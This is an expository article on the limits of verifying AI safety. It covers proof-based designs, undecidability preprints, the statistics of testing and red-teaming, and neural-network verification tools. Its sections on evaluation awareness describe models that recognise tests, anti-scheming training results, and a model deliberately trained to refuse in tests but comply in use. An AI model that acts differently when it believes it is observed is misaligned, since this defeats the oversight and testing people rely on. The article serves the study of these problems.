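Designers can choose to build only systems whose safety they can prove, instead of starting with an arbitrary program and then looking for a proof. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has long argued that they should. His *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) proposed that engineers model the hardware and software environment mathematically and prove within that model that a program obeys its constraints. He would begin with severely restricted systems, which run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under stated conditions, and limit their self-improvement so that these constraints continue to hold. *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) added that engineers should then move to more powerful systems in small steps, with provable confidence at each step.

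*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) developed this into a plan in which AI writes code together with a proof that the code meets its specification, and secure hardware runs the code only if the proof is valid. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the hardware only has to check the proof it is given, not decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard. A checker for Metamath, a system of formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.

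Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the plan's finished systems will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would help discover algorithms, which AI would then turn into ordinary code. Nobody has done this for the abilities of a large language model, so the plan gives no guarantee for today's models. Omohundro also warned that a theorem is only as reliable as its model of the machine, and that a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for places where that model is wrong. Whether such proofs can extend to effects in the physical world is a separate dispute.

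Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because computers have only finitely many states. This is correct for an exactly described finite machine, since a complete record of its possible states would prove any true property. But people usually know only that nobody has found a proof, and even the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down.

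A more modest restriction is to use only systems that always halt. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) note that an ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps. If its input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs. Melo and colleagues call the problem for such networks "decidable, though intractable".

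They add that an agent can lose this guarantee because, even if each call to the language model stops, nothing ensures that the surrounding software will stop calling it. They propose a counter, or a similar mechanism inside the model, that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Melo and colleagues also write that a guarantee of halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true only if the inputs are limited as well. Suppose a heater program receives a whole number n, runs W for n steps, and returns 11 if W has stopped by then and 5 otherwise. This program always halts, but it returns 11 for some n if and only if W eventually stops, so a perfect checker for programs of this form would again solve the halting problem. The network with L-bit inputs avoids this difficulty because it has finitely many possible inputs. Designers of an agent would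 need to limit both its number of steps and the amount of text it reads at each step.

### Claims about complexity

Most of the more ambitious recent results come from preprints, which have not gone through a journal's peer review. These preprints include Pérez-Acle's paper and Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026).

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. Hasan uses x to encode one interaction: an input, the system's output, and the policy the output must follow. P(x) means that the output follows the policy. The theorem states that, for any sound proof system whose proofs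 a program can list, and for every large enough n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n, a program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the x it mentions. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n bits. For large n, the program would therefore be a description of x much shorter than n bits, but the system has proved that no such description exists.

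Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant interactions above a certain complexity. This does not follow, because the unprovable part of the statement is K(x) > n, the claim that the interaction is complex. Suppose a heater receives a million random digits and returns 7. A checker can confirm that 7 lies between 0 and 10, although it cannot prove that the digits have no short description. Similarly, software can search any single reply of the frozen language model for the password, however complex the conversation. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, but a fixed proof checker would have to accept those proofs, so the conclusion, if correct, would apply to them too.

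### Claims about self-improvement and guardrails

A proof about a frozen model may no longer hold once the model changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, another preprint, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers a system that rewrites itself according to some rule. The main theorem on self-modification is that if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves that program's safety status. As Gumbau Mezquita says, this is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of staying safe.

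The theorem's assumption fails if designers choose an update rule that never breaks the property, such as one that installs only versions with a valid proof. An algorithm can also certify lasting safety for some systems whose behaviour keeps changing, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes that this is possible only once the behaviour has stopped changing. For example, suppose each update produces a program that answers request y as the old program answered y + 1, and the property is that the response to request 0 lies between 0 and 10. This rule can break the property, since a program that answers 5 to request 0 and 50 to request 1 is safe before the update and unsafe after it. But if the first program returns the remainder when y is divided by 11, every update changes the program's behaviour, and one short proof shows that every version returns a number from 0 to 10.

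Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, and this includes the frozen language model. But Gumbau Mezquita objects to Melo and colleagues that a self-improving system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might become, and that no algorithm can decide such claims for finite structures of every size. Boris Trakhtenbrot published the theorem about finite structures in 1950, and it applies only when their size has no upper limit. A self-improving system confined to one computer with fixed memory has only finitely many possible configurations, so checking all of them is again a question of how much computation it takes.

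In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study the gate that decides whether an AI system may install a proposed update. They show that no gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Gates that make random choices also fail, as do gates that only have to find one improvement among the proposals. The preprint includes proofs of its three main theorems that the proof assistant Lean can check. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result about single updates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

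The guarantees return if the gate judges updates by a limited test, such as performance within a fixed running time, and considers a limited number of proposals, because it can then run the test on every proposal. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the score on the limited test and lowers the true score, because the test does not cover what a program does after the time limit. A system could therefore get worse with each update even though its gate is reliable.

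*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines fallible gates that classify updates as safe or dangerous. If δ<sub>n</sub> is the probability of accepting a dangerous update at step n, the sum of all δ<sub>n</sub> must stay finite or dangerous updates will accumulate. The paper proves that when the permitted δ<sub>n</sub> falls as fast as n<sup>−p</sup>, with p greater than 1, a classifier cannot meet this condition and also keep accepting enough good updates. This limit does not apply to verifiers that check proofs, which is a reason to seek proofs.

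Apostol Vassilev argued in 2025, drawing on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that attackers can defeat any finite set of guardrails. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev's conclusion does not hold for every system. The heater program's two tests are a finite set of guardrails, and no ordinary number defeats them. A filter that blocked every reply of the frozen language model would also be unbeatable, though useless. The argument can apply only to guardrails that must judge open-ended text and still let useful answers through. Most chatbots need such guardrails, so their developers have good reason to expect new attacks. The argument does not rule out a proof about a fixed model with limited inputs.

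*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also uses Gödel's and Turing's methods. In the paper, a system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, "trusted" if people assume it is safe, and an "AGI" if it always matches or exceeds human ability. No system can be all three, because every safe, trusted system fails on some problems that a human can easily and provably solve. A conference version uses the more modest terms "accurate" and "human-level reasoning". The theorem limits which problems such a system can solve, but it does not rule out proofs about the system, such as a proof that it never reveals a password.

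### Impossible or too expensive

No perfect checker for all programs can exist, even with unlimited computing power. A checker for the frozen language model does exist, but running it would take more computation than anyone has. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has a finite number of positions, but at about 10<sup>44</sup> there are too many for anyone to solve the game by going through them all.

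Pérez-Acle shows that the computation a checker needs can also have a mathematical lower limit. Suppose every program must stop within T steps. A checker can then decide whether a program is safe by running it for T steps. Reading the code instead cannot always be much faster, because a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker reaches its verdict well before the limit, the program has time to do this. A checker that is right about every program must therefore spend roughly T steps on some of them. For programs with m bits of memory, the corresponding number of steps is about 2<sup>m</sup>, or over a million for 20 bits and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100.

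These limits describe the worst case. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps wrongly approved 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Unsafe behaviour in random programs rarely starts late, but an attacker who knows the test can write a program that becomes unsafe only after the test ends. The experiment does not show how often trained AI systems would behave unsafely only after a long delay.

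Faster computers will not make 10<sup>500</sup> separate runs feasible, but a proof doesn't always require running every input separately. How much computation it takes to prove something about a neural network depends on whether someone can find large groups of inputs that a single calculation covers, like the three groups in the heater's proof.

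## What testing can and cannot establish

When nobody can group a system's inputs for a proof, developers can still test the system on a sample of them and count the failures. If they find none, they can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often the system fails. This limit depends on several assumptions that tests of AI systems often violate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, and testers run it n times. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To obtain an upper limit, we look for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

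1. (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system's failure rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of runs of n tests would include at least one failure. When a run has no failures, statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. This shortcut is known as the rule of three, and it works well for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

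If an AI system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 uses. At that rate, a service with a million uses a day would fail 300 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show this.

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is far harder to demonstrate. It takes about three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Testers could finish in 34 years by running 10,000 copies at once, but only if nobody changed the software during the test.

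Two papers from 1993 reached this conclusion for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. To estimate how long it would take to reach that reliability by fixing bugs, Butler and Finelli took six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs, and extrapolated each trend. For each program, finding just the last of the bugs that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

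Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what to expect from a program if we know only that it has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

If a program has run without failure and testers have no other strong evidence of its reliability, it has an even chance of lasting as long again. After one year without failure, it has a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers need a billion failure-free hours or strong evidence from another source. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so testers need another long run without failure before they can trust the repaired program. Developers who retrain a model after a failure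 have the same problem.

### Someone who keeps trying

The same formula gives the probability that at least one of n attempts causes a failure, which is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 3 in 10,000, a single attempt has a 0.03% chance of success. Over 10,000 attempts the chance is

1 − 0.9997<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 95%

10,000 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate at which an attacker with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Restricting the number of attempts helps, since at the same failure rate an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. But the calculation treats each attempt as an independent random draw, and a real attacker learns from refusals and concentrates on whatever nearly worked.

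### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three applies only to the mix of inputs the testers drew from. A model that fails only in Welsh could pass any number of tests in English and then fail on nearly every request from a Welsh school. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two widely used collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users. The test prompts may be more similar to those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to test this.

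Results may not even carry over from one task to another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), all 140 handwritten attacks failed against a model operating a web browser. By the rule of three, the success rate of such attacks is below about 2%. When the same model worked as a coding agent in another set of tests, attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time.

The tests must also be independent, but people often write test prompts in families, by varying a template. If a model refuses one prompt in a family, it will probably refuse the others, so they add little evidence. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of prompts by

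1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between responses within it. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 153 independent prompts. The upper limit after a clean run would rise from 0.6% to about 2%.

Random variation in a model's replies also complicates testing. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which received 328 harmful prompts five times each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had led to a harmful response, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, the number that matters to users. Many benchmarks use each prompt only one or three times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that so few samples cannot show how often a model would fail if people kept sending it the same prompt.

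Testing also requires judging correctly whether each output is a failure. This is easy for the heater, but Butler and Finelli noted that checking a program's answer often takes much longer than running the program. AI developers often use another language model as the judge. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites studies in which the order of the answers influenced such judges, and in which judges failed to score answers to tasks they couldn't solve themselves. If a judge catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n, and 10,000 apparently clean tests are consistent with up to 600 failures a day instead of 300. If nobody knows what share the judge catches, the tests give no upper limit.

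### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Language models can often tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, OpenAI published an experiment on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The company trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But both models also became more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In a separate training run that included no safety training, it rose from 2% to 20.6%, so training against scheming is not the only cause of such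 increases.

OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness may have distorted the results. Its research partner Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, also wrote in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicated the findings. The increase in stated awareness looks too small to explain the whole fall in covert actions, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

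Researchers have tried to measure the effect by editing a model's reasoning, for example by inserting or deleting a remark that the situation might be a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), such edits changed the rate of covert actions in the 2025 experiment. A later study of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, found that the edits changed the models' answers little, if at all. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

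Newer models are good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The score was the probability that a model rates a random test transcript above a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) rated transcripts from some benchmarks as more than 83% likely, on average, to come from a test.

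These models were answering a direct question, so their answers don't show that they would consider unprompted whether they were being tested, or act on their conclusion. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. It cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test also refused more requests, which inflated their safety scores. It also cites a study in which changing a model's internal representation of being in a test changed how often the model complied with harmful requests.

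*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the tests unreliable. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that auditors publish a restricted claim about a model instead of a score. They would first check whether the model behaves differently in tests and in use, whether it remarks on being tested, whether there are internal signs that it recognises a test, and whether cues in the prompt change its behaviour. Outsiders can start with behaviour, which they can examine without access to the developer's internal systems.

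### Systems that no behavioural test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro's theorem is a version of Seth and Sankarapu's argument about identical answers. Any test procedure covers only a finite set of interactions. If two models behave identically in all of them, with the same probabilities, but differently elsewhere, no one can tell from the results which model produced them.

The theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists, and it doesn't establish how likely a developer is to train one by accident. It also doesn't require a model to deceive anyone, since a model that merely depends on a feature shared by all the tests would produce the same results.

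Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid containing lava. One agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it if there are guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. All the test layouts have guardrails, but in use the guardrails are missing half the time. Santos-Grueiro simulated 100,000 runs of each agent in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
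|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when there are no guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

A handful of tests without guardrails would have exposed the difference, even though a billion more tests with them would not have. In practice, testers may not know which feature of their tests is hiding a difference in the way the guardrails did.

Santos-Grueiro also built such a system from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, by training it to output "refuse" after one set of background instructions, which stood for a test, and "comply" after another, which stood for real use. On new prompts it followed this pattern every time. Given 1,440 prompts with reworded real-use instructions, however, the model output "refuse" 501 times and "comply" once, and its other outputs were in the wrong format. A tester who imitated real use without its exact wording would therefore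 have almost entirely missed the "comply" behaviour. Santos-Grueiro created this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not how common it is.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. Let I be the amount of information that a model's input carries about whether it is in a test, on a scale where a perfectly reliable sign scores about 0.69. Let V be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any behaviour. Santos-Grueiro derives the limit

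V ≤ √(2I)

If the input carries no information about whether the model is being tested or used for real, the model must behave the same way in both settings. But if the amount of information, I, is even 0.005, the probability of a given behavior can differ between them by up to 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference below one in a million, testers would have to bring I below 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, and nobody has a way to confirm that for real conversations.

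### What red-team results can support

Red-teamers try to make a system fail. If they succeed and can repeat the result, they have shown that the failure is possible. Kaur calculates how much we learn when they find no failures.

Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful outputs at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. A test with no harmful outputs is more likely at the lower rate, so it shifts the odds towards that rate. The table shows how many independent prompts are needed for a model with the higher rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing them all, and how many a model must pass without a failure to shift the odds tenfold.

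| Higher rate | Less than a 5% chance of passing | Tenfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 prompts | 458 prompts |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The eight test collections that Kaur examined each contain at most 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have at most a 5% chance of passing every prompt, but none is large enough to meet that standard for a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench 59% of the time. Comparing models takes even more prompts, about 3,700 per model to reliably detect a drop in the harm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

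A test that produces no harmful outputs can be good evidence about common harms. At an assumed harm rate of 1 in 100 prompts, 520 prompts without a harmful output are stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be. The same result is nearly worthless as evidence about rare, catastrophic harms. These figures depend on assumed harm rates because developers have published few measurements.

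Skilled red-teamers can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of

(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9

At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, shifting the odds as much would take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts. But if the campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Even if a red team has a high success rate against unsafe models, its failure is therefore informative only if acceptable models usually resist it.

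To estimate the 90% figure, evaluators must run the campaign against a model they know is unsafe. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the campaign's success rate against them. Even a published rate could be too optimistic, since the model under test might recognise the campaign and hide what it can do.

### Certificates for a defined set of prompts

Testers can avoid the question of whether their prompts represent real use by making a claim only about prompts they have defined. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. The user writes a program that describes a set of prompts and the probability of each. The software draws prompts independently from this set, sends them to the model and checks the responses. It then calculates a range for the probability of a desirable response, usually with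 95% confidence. A standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the same reasoning as the rule of three but also works when some tests fail.

One Lumos program tests whole conversations. It represents harmful questions as points in a network and links those with similar meanings. A random path through the network forms a conversation in which each question leads naturally to the next. The certificate bounds how often such conversations produce a harmful reply.

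Some certificates show that a model is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in a set of scenes with right turns in the rain. They also found that a small language model, Qwen-3 (4B), had at least a 24% chance of revealing private e-mail information under a set of adversarial prompts. For the privacy result, they sampled prompts at random and used a tool to calculate limits over all the responses the model could give to each prompt.

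The clinic from the privacy example could use the same approach. Suppose it combines 2,000 invented patient records, 50 ways of asking for information and 10 outside addresses into a million prompts. It tests the assistant on 10,000 of them, drawn at random, and finds no e-mail that breaks its rule against copying 40 characters from a private record. The clinic can then be 95% confident that the assistant breaks the rule on fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts from this set, because the draws are independent and software can apply the rule without error.

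This certificate remains valid even if the assistant recognises the invented records, because it covers only the assistant's responses to those prompts. But the assistant may treat real patients' records differently. Up to 300 of the million prompts could still cause a leak every time, and an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly. Retraining the assistant would invalidate the certificate, even if the prompts stayed the same.

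### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a list of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often the list contains the correct one. Suppose the clinic uses a model to assign a diagnosis code to each letter from a hospital, and the model gives every possible code a score.

1. The clinic takes 99 past letters with known codes and notes the score that the model gave to the correct code for each.
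2. It finds the tenth-lowest of these 99 scores and uses it as a threshold.
3. For a new letter, it lists every code whose score is at least the threshold.

If the new letter comes from the same source as the old ones, the list will contain its correct code at least 90% of the time. Because the source is the same, the correct code's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is added to the other 99 scores. The list omits the correct code only if its score falls below the threshold, which puts it among the ten lowest of the 100. The probability of this is at most 10/100.

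The proof makes no assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is. A poor model still satisfies the guarantee, but its lists will be long. A doctor who must review every code on a long list will spend more time and may still choose the wrong one.

The 90% is also an average over all letters and over the random choice of the 99 examples. If 5% of letters concern a rare disease, the lists could omit the correct code for every one of them and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee no longer applies if a new hospital starts sending letters in a different style, or if someone writes a letter to mislead the model.

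## Proving properties of the neural network

The tests in the previous section run a model on one input at a time. Because a trained network is a fixed calculation, a program can also analyse a range of inputs at once. This produces a *certified bound*, a proved limit on the network's output for every input in that range. Researchers can compute useful bounds for networks that advise aircraft or classify images, but so far not for the behaviour that matters most in large language models.

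### Bounding an output

A typical unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Here is a network with one input, x, and two such units:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x)
h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>

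Suppose x can be any number from 0.4 to 0.6, and we want to prove that y is at least 0.35. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

1. x is always positive, so h<sub>1</sub> lies in [0.4, 0.6].
2. x − 0.5 lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so h<sub>2</sub> lies in [0, 0.1].
3. y is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and at most 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

The range [0.3, 0.6] is correct but too wide to prove the property. For y to be 0.3, h<sub>1</sub> must be 0.4, which happens only when x is 0.4, and h<sub>2</sub> must be 0.1, which happens only when x is 0.6. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x. The simple checker raised a false alarm about the heater program x − x for the same reason.

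We can repair this by splitting the range at 0.5 and treating each half separately:

- If x is in [0.4, 0.5], h<sub>2</sub> is 0 and y lies in [0.4, 0.5].
- If x is in [0.5, 0.6], h<sub>1</sub> lies in [0.5, 0.6] and h<sub>2</sub> in [0, 0.1], so y lies in [0.4, 0.6].

In both cases y is at least 0.4, which proves the property. We split at 0.5 because the second unit switches on there, so the network is a linear formula on either side. Above 0.5, for instance, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

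Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the graph of h<sub>2</sub> never rises above the straight line 0.5(x − 0.4), which joins its two endpoints. So

y ≥ x − 0.5(x − 0.4) = 0.5x + 0.2 ≥ 0.4

This works because the bound on h<sub>2</sub> is a formula in x, so the subtraction accounts for the shared input. In a network with many layers, however, the gaps between such lines and the true functions add up, so a verifier usually has to split as well.

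### Why splitting can double the work

Each split creates two smaller problems, one with a unit fixed as on and the other with it fixed as off, and each may need another split. In the example, only the second unit could be either on or off. If n units are undecided, there can be 2<sup>n</sup> cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300.

A better method is unlikely to avoid this growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

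The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a set of switches and a list of n requirements, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The network has one input per switch, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Let q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and q<sub>3</sub> be 1 or 0 depending on whether each alternative holds. A single ReLU is enough to calculate

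c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> + q<sub>3</sub>))

which is 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up the values of c for all the requirements. The total can reach n only if some setting of the switches satisfies every requirement, so anyone who can prove that the total stays below n has proved that the puzzle has no solution. A few more units exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1.

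A computer can always answer this question given enough time, unlike the questions that no general checker can decide. The theorem also concerns the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be much easier to check.

### The aircraft network

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

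Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy many linear constraints. To prove a property of a network, it searches for an input that violates the property. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets them be inconsistent at first, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off. In a comparison on eight simple properties, Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds, while the best of five existing solvers solved three in four hours.

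The harder properties took much longer:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time for solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft directly ahead never leads to "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| For a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
| For such an aircraft, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
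| A nearby aircraft approaching from the left leads to "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 hours |

The 35 violations came from a fault in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

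The proofs cover every combination of the five numbers within the stated ranges, which the system's earlier test of 1.5 million simulated encounters could not do. But the proofs concern only the advice. Katz and colleagues did not show that aircraft following the advice avoid collisions, and left that to later work.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, which now dominates research on neural-network verification. A network is locally robust at an input if no change to the input below a chosen size, δ, alters its answer. At one of the five inputs they tried, a network was robust for a δ of 0.025 but not for 0.05. Proving robustness for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and they managed it only for small networks.

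### Current tools

Most leading tools use a method called branch and bound. They calculate a bound on the network's output and stop if it proves the property. They also search for an input that violates the property. If neither step succeeds, they split the problem and repeat both steps on each part, often handling thousands of parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

The tool α,β-CROWN uses straight-line bounds like the one in our example and adjusts their slopes to make the result as tight as possible. For instance, any line a(x − 0.5) with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below h<sub>2</sub>. Raising the slope from 0 to 1 lowers the proven upper bound on y from 0.6 to 0.5, which is y's true maximum. The tool then splits any cases these bounds leave undecided into smaller ones.

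α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 entries. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each of which combined a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The median tool solved 53%. Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108 tasks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

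The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Property | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same class | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The aircraft advice meets the 2017 properties | 186 | 100% |
| ml4acopf | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings for a power grid stay close to its physical limits | 69 | 98.6% |
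| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | A small change to an image leaves its class unchanged | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | As above | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | As above | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | As above, with changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 100% |

The aircraft properties show how much the tools have improved. In 2017, some of the properties took days to check or produced no answer. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

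Solve rates depend heavily on how people chose the tasks. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed the images that a basic method could verify. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks, and it solved 95% of them within 1,000 seconds each. The competition used 60 of these tasks, deliberately including many of the hardest, and the same tool solved 63% of those.

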